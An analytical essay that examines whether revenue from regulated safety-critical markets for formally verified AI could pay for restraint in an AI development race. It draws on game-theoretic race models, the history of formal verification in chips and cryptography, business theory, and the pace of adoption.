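Roussel and colleagues also allow the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the benefit of winning. They model two countries that each choose between racing and a moratorium, and they let one country start ahead. If the leader is worried enough, it may pause while the other country races to overtake it. Dalrymple's game can't produce this outcome because its players are identical. When the leader already wants to stop, income from verified AI would have to go to the country that is behind.

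### How patient are the players?

The 5.33% discount rate is what investors could then earn on safe short-term loans. A company with a 10% rate would accept only 7 years of restraint without income, compared with 13 at 5.33%. In the thesis's main example, its α would be 0.49, so it would face a prisoner's dilemma. Dalrymple also considered a rate of 1%, which economists sometimes use for the distant future. Restraint without income would then be stable for about 69 years. A government might accept such a rate, but a company that has to satisfy investors probably wouldn't.

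The result also depends on the assumption that value flows steadily. If the value of mainstream AI grew by 3% a year, a larger share of it would arrive after the restraint ended. In the ten-year example, α would rise to 0.83, of which income during the restraint would supply only 0.03. Growth would therefore reduce the loss from waiting, but it would also make the income less important.

The formula leaves out the customers, staff and influence that a player may lose by pausing and be unable to recover when the restraint ends. An agreement among all the players would limit this loss, which is one more reason the game depends on agreement.

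### More than two players

Cooperation in the stag hunt gets harder as more players join. If one defector is enough to restart the race and the payoffs are the same as in the ten-year example, a player with one rival needs to be 57% sure the rival will hold back to justify holding back too. With two rivals who decide independently, each has to be about 75% likely to hold back, and with five, about 89%.

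*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race among three companies, each of which decides how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. In the model, AI takes 18 months to go from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human experts in every field when the companies race, and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The inputs come from an illustrative scenario, so these figures aren't forecasts.

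Gan then asks why the companies move so fast. At racing speed, one more month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 8.3 percentage points, yet the companies don't slow down. Impatience and rivals bearing part of the danger explain only 0.75 of those points, so competition for the commercial lead must explain the rest. This weakens the offset claim, because income from regulated markets compensates a company for waiting but doesn't reduce the reward for being first.

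The companies in Gan's model care only about the end of the race, so what they earn from customers on the way doesn't count. This exaggerates the role of the prize for a company that needs money now. But Gan's model and Dalrymple's game lead to the same conclusion about acting alone. When one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. An accord that six leading AI and chip companies signed at the White House in September 2026 requires safety audits but sets no limit on speed, and in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race.

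### Races in which players can respond

Dalrymple's players choose once, but real developers can watch each other and change their minds. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that continuously choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses steadily. If the more advanced company gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both face a risk of disaster that would end their profits.

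Fudenberg and Koh compare two equilibria, racing and pacing. In pacing, companies advance no faster than safety research once they have caught up with it. Of the two, only racing is an equilibrium when the danger is low, and only pacing is when it is high. At intermediate levels of danger, both are possible, as in a stag hunt.

Let a be the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profits, b the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and g the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Two companies that are level with each other and with safety research do better to pace together than to race together if the yearly hazard from racing is at least

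(1 − g)(a − b)

If racing together would raise both companies' profits by 4% a year and safety research moves at half their top speed, the hazard has to be at least 2% a year. If better verification raised the speed of safety research to three quarters of their top speed, 1% would be enough. So verified AI can help even if it has no customers, by making safety research faster. However, faster safety research doesn't guarantee restraint, because racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the companies.

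The companies in this model also keep selling what they have already built while they pace. Dalrymple's wording suggests that restraint would still allow such sales, because the restriction applies to superhuman AI. If so, his α₀ seems too small. Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing is harder to sustain if companies can hide their internal progress, since a company can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

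*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which two safe players get 1 point each per round and two unsafe players get 2 each. Over the whole race, including the prize, two players who always choose safety get 59 each, while two who never do get 68 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Safety is therefore better for the pair only when the risk of disaster is above about 13%. With an extra 9 points each, safe players would be as well off as unsafe ones even with no risk of disaster, but each player would still be tempted to choose the unsafe option in every round.

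*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that supporters of racing overestimate the benefit of winning, and that when one side races, the other becomes more likely to race. It also warns readers to trust only the order of the payoffs in its tables, and the same caution applies to the thesis. Calculations to two decimal places can show which inputs matter, but they can't establish that 5% is enough and 4% isn't.

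### How much of AI's value is in these markets?

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of α₀ for regulated safety-critical sectors. The closest figure comes from Dalrymple, who told The Cognitive Revolution that 5% to 12% of GDP comes from tasks for which people could write a full specification with a single correct solution. He was describing a very strict form of safety, in which a superintelligent AI can give only the right answer or none, and so has no room to do harm. He called that share of GDP a lot, but much less than unrestricted AI could offer.

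This is an estimate of α₀ only if AI adds value in proportion to GDP and verified systems take over all of these tasks. Even then, the top of the range is below the thesis's 16.9%. The figure also covers tasks outside regulated sectors, so it is probably too high for the markets in the bet.

The size of the sectors gives another rough check on α₀. In the United States, utilities produce about 1.5% of GDP, and transport and warehousing about 3.5%. Health care and social assistance produce another 7% to 8%, but mostly through people looking after patients, work that no verified controller could do. If verified controllers could do the tasks behind 20% to 100% of AI's value in utilities and transport, α₀ would be between 1% and 5%. Medical devices would add a little. The upper end is very optimistic, because much of AI's value to an airline or an electricity company would come from office work.

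Estimates for individual applications also suggest a low figure. The earlier guess was that a verified controller on Britain's grid would save about £290 million a year. If general AI were worth a tenth of Britain's roughly £3 trillion GDP, it would take about 50 applications of that size to reach 5% of that value, and about 175 to reach 16.9%.

Income during a restraint could be much higher if developers kept selling less dangerous general AI. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview about a scenario in which the US and China agree to delay superintelligence, yet growth roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s. In that scenario, α₀ might be well above 17%. But most of the income would come from ordinary AI products, so it would make restraint affordable without supporting the claim that regulated markets can pay for it.

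With α₀ between 1% and 5%, regulated markets would add 0.4 to 2 percentage points to α over ten years. At the thesis's 50% accident risk, that would extend the longest stable restraint from 13.1 years to between 13.3 and 14.2. Dalrymple's α₀ of 12% would extend it to 15.9 years. At a 15% accident risk, an α₀ of 5% would extend it by only two months, from 2.9 years to 3.1.

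## Would success in these markets spread to general-purpose AI?

Income from regulated markets would pay for only a little restraint. Success there could therefore offset the cost of safety only if it also changed what companies do elsewhere, either by making proof normal in other industries or by changing how developers build and release general-purpose models.

Some of the work on a verified controller could be reused in another industry. A proof checker, a neural network verifier and the design of a runtime monitor would work as well for a battery as for a drone. But engineers would have to rewrite the world model and the safety specification, because these describe one system. A proof that a drone is safe in gusts of up to 0.2 metres a second would not help them show that an insulin pump is safe.

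Success could still spread through cheaper tools, standards that other regulators copy, insurance and liability, or changes in what experts think is possible.

### Cheaper tools

ARIA's toolkit will be open source by default, so that others can build on it after the programme ends. Ammann compares its most ambitious form to the relational model of 1970, the theory behind SQL databases. The comparison also suggests a limit, because although databases spread to every industry, each company still had to decide what its own tables should contain.

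Cheaper tools help most where cost is the only obstacle. *Federated Formal Verification* (2026) lists eight widely used systems for keeping copies of data in agreement, none of which has a published machine-checked proof of its code. Testers have found serious failures in such systems, and engineers know fairly precisely what they should do. The paper attributes the lack of proofs to the time they take, which AI is already reducing.

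*Specifications Don't Exist*, an article by Galois, an American company that carries out verification projects for clients, describes a limit on how far verification could spread. It argues that compilers, cryptographic libraries and microkernels are unusual because people can write down what they should do, which nobody can do for a web browser. Galois spent several years trying to formalise the PDF document format, which has a public standard, a huge number of example files and many working readers. But PDF readers try to open faulty files, and each repairs them differently, so the resulting specification neither matched real readers nor defined correct behaviour. The article predicts that if AI makes proofs cheap, engineers will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then get stuck for lack of specifications.

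A general-purpose assistant is much harder to specify than a PDF reader, but cheaper tools could help with the software around it. Engineers could prove that an AI agent can't make a payment without a person's approval, whatever the model inside it does, just as the drone's monitor works whatever its network does. This would make some uses of general AI safer. But it would give the developer of a verified grid controller no advantage over the model's developer, who could use the same open-source tools.

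### Standards that regulators copy

Safety standards have spread between industries. The International Electrotechnical Commission published a general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, in the late 1990s, and the car industry adapted it in 2011 as ISO 26262. Railways and chemical plants have their own versions. The method of ranking functions by risk and requiring stricter evidence for riskier ones carried over, but each industry had to identify its own hazards.

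IEC 61508 recommends formal methods at its highest safety level but lets developers use other techniques, so the industries that adapted it did not inherit a requirement for proof. Other industries would benefit more from copying a rule that accepts certificates for learned controllers, but the draft aviation standard has no such rule.

Even a good rule for controllers would be hard to extend to general AI. The EU's AI Act treats the two separately. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have to reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. A regulator can require all of this without a specification of how the model must behave, but a requirement for proof would need one.

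People who weren't involved in producing a proof also need to trust it. Ammann writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A regulator who didn't supervise the work needs a reason to believe that the proof applies to the version of the product on sale. ARIA funds research on this problem, and the results would be useful to any regulator that accepted proofs.

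### Insurance and liability

Insurers have spread safety practices before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected boilers before insuring them. Its construction specifications later influenced the American boiler code of 1915. Boilers were similar enough that inspectors could apply what they learned from one to the next, and explosions were common enough to show which practices mattered.

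An insurer could also use a certificate, but only as part of calculating the premium. Suppose an accident would cost £1 billion and a certificate limits its yearly probability to 1 in 10,000. If the world model is right, the expected loss is at most £100,000 a year. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and that a wrong model makes the yearly chance of an accident 1 in 10. That adds £1 million a year to the expected loss, ten times the £100,000 limit. The premium would depend mostly on the insurer's opinion of the model, and an insurer with a long record of claims from unverified controllers might find the risk of those controllers easier to price.

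Liability makes buyers pay for harm to others, which the value of unverified AI to the buyer (U) otherwise leaves out. In the invented example of the buyer's choice, unverified AI was worth 100 and verified AI 60. If these are millions of pounds a year and an accident costs the buyer £1 billion, verified AI is the better choice only if it reduces the yearly chance of an accident by more than 4 percentage points. Few operators would run a system that has an accident every 25 years, so most unverified products that reach the market will be safer than that. With damages of £10 billion, a reduction of just over 0.4 points would be enough, but few operators could pay that much.

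Strict liability for developers of general-purpose models might slow the models' release. It would not lead developers to buy certificates, because nobody can write a specification that covers most of the harm a general assistant might do.

### Proof by example

ARIA also hopes that working systems with quantitative guarantees will change what engineers, regulators and AI safety researchers believe is achievable. The record so far is discouraging, because seL4 and the HACMS helicopter convinced many experts that proof was possible, yet proof did not become normal practice. Galois' *What Works (and Doesn't) Selling Formal Methods* notes that seL4 and the verified compiler CompCert were research projects, and that a commercial project also has to be worth more to the client than other uses of the money.

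A power grid run by a verified controller would show that other grids could have one too. It would be much weaker evidence about chatbots, which lack a specification to verify against. It would also do little to resolve the stag hunt between rival developers, each of whom needs assurance that the other will hold back too.

### Chips after the Pentium bug

Chip design is the best example of proof succeeding commercially. In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes gave slightly wrong answers when dividing. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), which examined the chip's circuits, traced the bug to a mathematical mistake that left 16 entries out of a lookup table. Five of the missing entries could cause errors. Intel considered the bug "an extremely minor technical problem", but after weeks of bad publicity it agreed to replace every faulty chip, at a cost of $475 million.

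According to *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a talk by an Intel engineer, the company had been funding academic research on verification since 1990. It set up its own research group early in 1995, had verified the whole floating-point unit of the Pentium Pro by 1998, and has used the method in production since 1999. The bug gave Intel a reason to adopt a technique that was nearly ready. Without the earlier research, the same loss might have led only to more testing.

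Proof then had to compete with testing on cost. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*, by Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, describes this competition for the part of a 2008 chip that does its calculations. Testing could not cover every case, since a single instruction with two 80-bit inputs has 2¹⁶⁰ possible input combinations. Simulations of the whole chip ran at two or three cycles per second, compared with 2.66 billion on the finished product, so all the simulation Intel could do before manufacture amounted to a few minutes of real use.

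For this part of the chip, the team replaced Intel's main form of pre-manufacture testing with proof. The work took about 20 person-years, with a team about as large as a testing team or slightly larger. Three bugs still reached the manufactured chip, the fewest for any major part of the design. The first came from an incomplete specification, the second was in circuits the team had not yet verified, and the third was in circuits that met their specification, which was wrong.

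Proof succeeded in an open market, without a regulator having to bar unverified circuits. The verified circuits were as fast as unverified ones, and proof replaced testing that had cost about as much. This was possible because arithmetic has a precise specification, mistakes in manufactured chips are expensive to correct, and Intel could reuse its work. Many of its proofs are based on those for the Pentium 4, and O'Leary says that the cost of verifying a design matters less than the cost of verifying it again.

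The method spread to other makers of the same kind of circuit, including IBM and AMD. By 2021 it had been standard for two decades in virtually all of Intel's Core processors, according to *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021). But progress was slower in the rest of the chip, where the specification is often English text, tables and diagrams. O'Leary adds that engineers also have to model the neighbouring parts, an effort that limits the use of formal methods.

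Thirty years after the Pentium bug, formal proof is still strongest in chip arithmetic, where it started. SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification* reported, from an industry survey, that 35% of chip designs used formal property checking, which usually proves much less than Intel's method does. Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) found that fewer projects than before get a working chip at the first attempt, and suggests that risk increasingly comes from interactions between hardware, software and other parts of the system.

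### Cryptographic libraries

Cryptography had most of the same advantages. Public standards define each algorithm mathematically and seldom change. A small mistake can expose everyone who uses the code. According to *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, a 2025 OpenSSL Conference presentation, a verified version of any modern algorithm probably exists, with no need to give up speed.

A few libraries also serve almost everyone. *Fiat Cryptography*, a project that generates verified code for the arithmetic inside encryption, estimates that its code probably runs in over 95% of browsers' secure web connections. Amazon Web Services (2026) uses formal methods on a library that performs trillions of operations a day. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes similar work on the library behind Windows and Azure. Apple has published proofs for its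 new quantum-resistant encryption, along with the tools it used. The library that contains this code runs on more than 2.5 billion devices, according to Help Net Security's *Apple makes its quantum-resistant encryption open source*.

A proof is almost free for each user when its cost is spread over many users. If a proof cost $10 million, it would add 0.4 cents to the cost of each of 2.5 billion devices. But a national grid has one operator, so a proof specific to that grid has only one buyer.

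The companies that maintain the libraries replaced existing code with verified code that did the same job, so people who browse the web never had to choose it. Installing a verified controller is a bigger decision, because the operator has to trust a model of its own grid and let a machine act on the grid.

Even here, a proof can give false confidence. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries. Nine were in code that the proofs did not cover, including one that caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Galois listed 30 or 40 caveats for its own proofs about Amazon's library, and warned that such caveats tend to disappear as engineers explain a result to managers and managers explain it to the public.

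Browsers contain this verified arithmetic, but the rest of their code remains unverified. Verifying the arithmetic did not produce a specification for the code around it.

### Why most software never followed

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification*, Brugger, Denis and Müller (2025) interviewed 30 people who use formal proof and analysed 29 of the interviews. Twenty-two said that proof is most useful for critical software, eleven said that it needs well-defined requirements, and several said that the code should be stable. Ten described its cost relative to its benefits as a barrier, and one called it "ridiculously expensive". Most participants were researchers and 17 had helped develop the tools they used, so they probably liked proof more than the average engineer does.

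Galois gives a similar account of its sales calls, most of which didn't lead to a project. Clients had already allowed for the cost of bugs, and they could usually find more bugs by writing more tests. Tests give results sooner than a proof, which may deliver little until it is nearly finished.

One maker of high-assurance systems believed its products were already more reliable than its rivals' and that extra reliability would not win sales. Its problem was compliance testing, because it couldn't sell the product without millions of tests that its engineers had to write largely by hand.

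This is encouraging for the entry claim, since regulated companies will pay for whatever reduces that burden. But proofs reduce it only if the regulator accepts them in place of tests. This also gives no reason to expect verified AI to spread beyond regulated markets, because a company that sells a chatbot has no such tests to replace.

### Beachheads and disruption

Two well-known business theories describe how a product moves out of its first market. In *Crossing the Chasm* (1991), the consultant Geoffrey Moore advises a company with a new technology to win one narrow group of customers completely, called a beachhead. Satisfied customers then recommend the product to others with similar needs. One of Moore's examples is Documentum, which sold document software to the drug company departments that prepare applications to regulators, which could run to hundreds of thousands of pages. Documentum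 later sold to chemical plants and oil refineries, and then to banks.

Verified AI is a beachhead strategy, and Documentum shows that a regulated market can be a good place to start. Documentum's later customers could use much the same software because they supplied their own documents, but verified controllers would be harder to reuse. A neighbouring grid operator could use much the same controller after rebuilding the world model. A water company might reuse the tools and the runtime design. A hospital that wanted an assistant to talk to patients could reuse very little.

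Clayton Christensen, a professor at Harvard Business School, described a different path in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A disruptive product starts out worse than the established one by the usual measures, but is cheaper or more convenient. It first wins customers whom the leading companies don't mind losing, then improves until it is good enough for the rest. Small American steel mills, which melted scrap, began with reinforcing bars, the least demanding and least profitable product. Large steelmakers willingly gave up that business. The small mills then moved into structural steel and eventually sheet steel.

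Verified controllers are sold first to the customers who need the most assurance, and they usually cost more than the alternative. Christensen's theory therefore fits general-purpose AI better. General-purpose AI is cheap, convenient and sometimes wrong, and people first used it for jobs where mistakes matter little. As it becomes more reliable, it can take on more demanding jobs. On this path, developers of verified AI would retreat to regulated markets, as the large steelmakers retreated to sheet steel.

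Verified AI could take the disruptive path only if proof saved money. That might happen for software, if a proof is cheaper than having people review AI-written code. It is less likely for controllers, because somebody still has to build and check each world model.

### How the money compares

Investment in general AI is far larger than any visible investment in verified AI. *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue reached $115.8 billion. Data centres supplied about 93% of this, or nearly $50 million an hour. The table compares this hourly revenue with three investments in verification, converting pounds at $1.30.

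| Investment in verification | Amount | Time Nvidia takes to sell as much to data centres |
|---|---|---|
| ARIA's whole programme, over four years | £59 million | about an hour and a half |
| ARIA's eight cybersecurity projects (part of the programme) | £22 million | about 35 minutes |
| Sequent's first funding round | $2.2 million | under 3 minutes |

The comparison is rough because data centres also do work unrelated to general-purpose models, and companies such as Intel, Apple and Amazon don't publish what they spend on verification. But even if total spending on verification were a hundred times ARIA's budget, Nvidia's data-centre revenue would match it in about a week.

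Sequent, the London startup in the table, uses AI to search for proofs about software and a separate program without AI to check them. Dina (2026), in *London startup Sequent raises $2.2M to mathematically prove code safe*, writes that Sequent's first paying customer was Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. In July 2023 thieves took more than $60 million from Curve and other projects by using a compiler bug that Sequent's chief executive had accidentally introduced. Curve turned to proofs after an expensive failure and without a regulator requiring them, much as Intel did.

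General AI spending also pays for much of the progress in proof, since products like Sequent's run on models that other companies trained. Jaan Tallinn, who led an early investment in Anthropic, owns one of the two firms that led Sequent's funding round.

### General models in physical work

General models are starting to do physical work without proofs. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, Artificial Analysis (2026) had language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. In other tests in 2026, Anthropic found that models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks by supervising a controller that had already learned to move.

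Models can also write the control software. The Decoder's *AI models fail at robot control without human designed building blocks* describes an AI agent that wrote such code from simple components and matched or beat human-written code on four of seven tasks. Other robots learn from human demonstrations. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of everyday tasks says he expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots did both using only cameras after people had shown them each task hundreds of times, and nobody had to write a world model or a specification.

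Industry is testing such robots too. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid running its models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. One failure in 25 attempts would be unacceptable for an aircraft, but it may be tolerable for packing if a failure means a dropped part and the robot can't reach anyone. As with driverless taxis and Utah's prescriptions, restrictions on how the system is used can make up for the lack of a proof.

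Simulated tasks and one trial show general AI starting with undemanding physical work, as disruption theory would predict, but they don't show that general models will soon run power grids. A mistake there is much more serious, and a controller may have less than a second to react.

This trend might still create customers for verification. A runtime monitor fits naturally between a language model and the separate controller it supervises. As with the drone, the robot's maker could change the model without redoing the proof, as long as the robot and its surroundings stayed the same. This may be the most plausible way for verification to spread to general-purpose AI, but only in physical work, where people can write the specification. The monitor's supplier would also be selling a small component, while the model's developer earned most of the money.

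### What if safety-critical sectors adopt AI slowly?

Verified AI would have more time if general models took decades to enter these sectors. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish new methods, useful products and widespread adoption. They argue that methods can advance very fast while adoption still takes decades. Factories, for example, took almost 40 years to get large productivity gains from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working practices around it.

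Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They examined about 50 uses of prediction to make decisions about people, such as judging the risk that someone will commit a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Driverless cars took more than twenty years to develop because each improvement needed data from the road, and safety limited how quickly companies could expand testing.

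Slow adoption affects the bet in two opposite ways. It keeps unverified rivals out, so a buyer who installs a verified controller has longer to recover the cost. But verified controllers are also new, and they face the same caution from regulators and staff. In Dalrymple's game, an income of 5% of mainstream AI's value adds 2 percentage points to what players keep over a ten-year restraint. If customers began to buy only after five years, the income would add 0.9 points, and if adoption took longer than the restraint, it would add nothing.

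Proof might speed up real-world testing and data collection, the step that held back driverless cars. A monitor that keeps a new controller within safe limits could let developers start testing earlier. That would help verified AI enter these sectors first, though developers of unverified controllers could use the same kind of monitor.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*, accepts that organisations limit the speed of adoption, especially where safety matters, but objects that Narayanan and Kapoor use this to play down AI's overall impact. Hospitals and grids could adopt AI slowly while offices and software companies adopt it quickly. The opening for verified controllers would then stay protected, but their share of AI's total value would shrink.

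Slow sectors can also admit bad products. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the need for caution with a tool that hospitals had already installed, made by the health software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in Epic's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. A proof might not have helped the hospitals, because a model built from the same records could have contained the same mistake.
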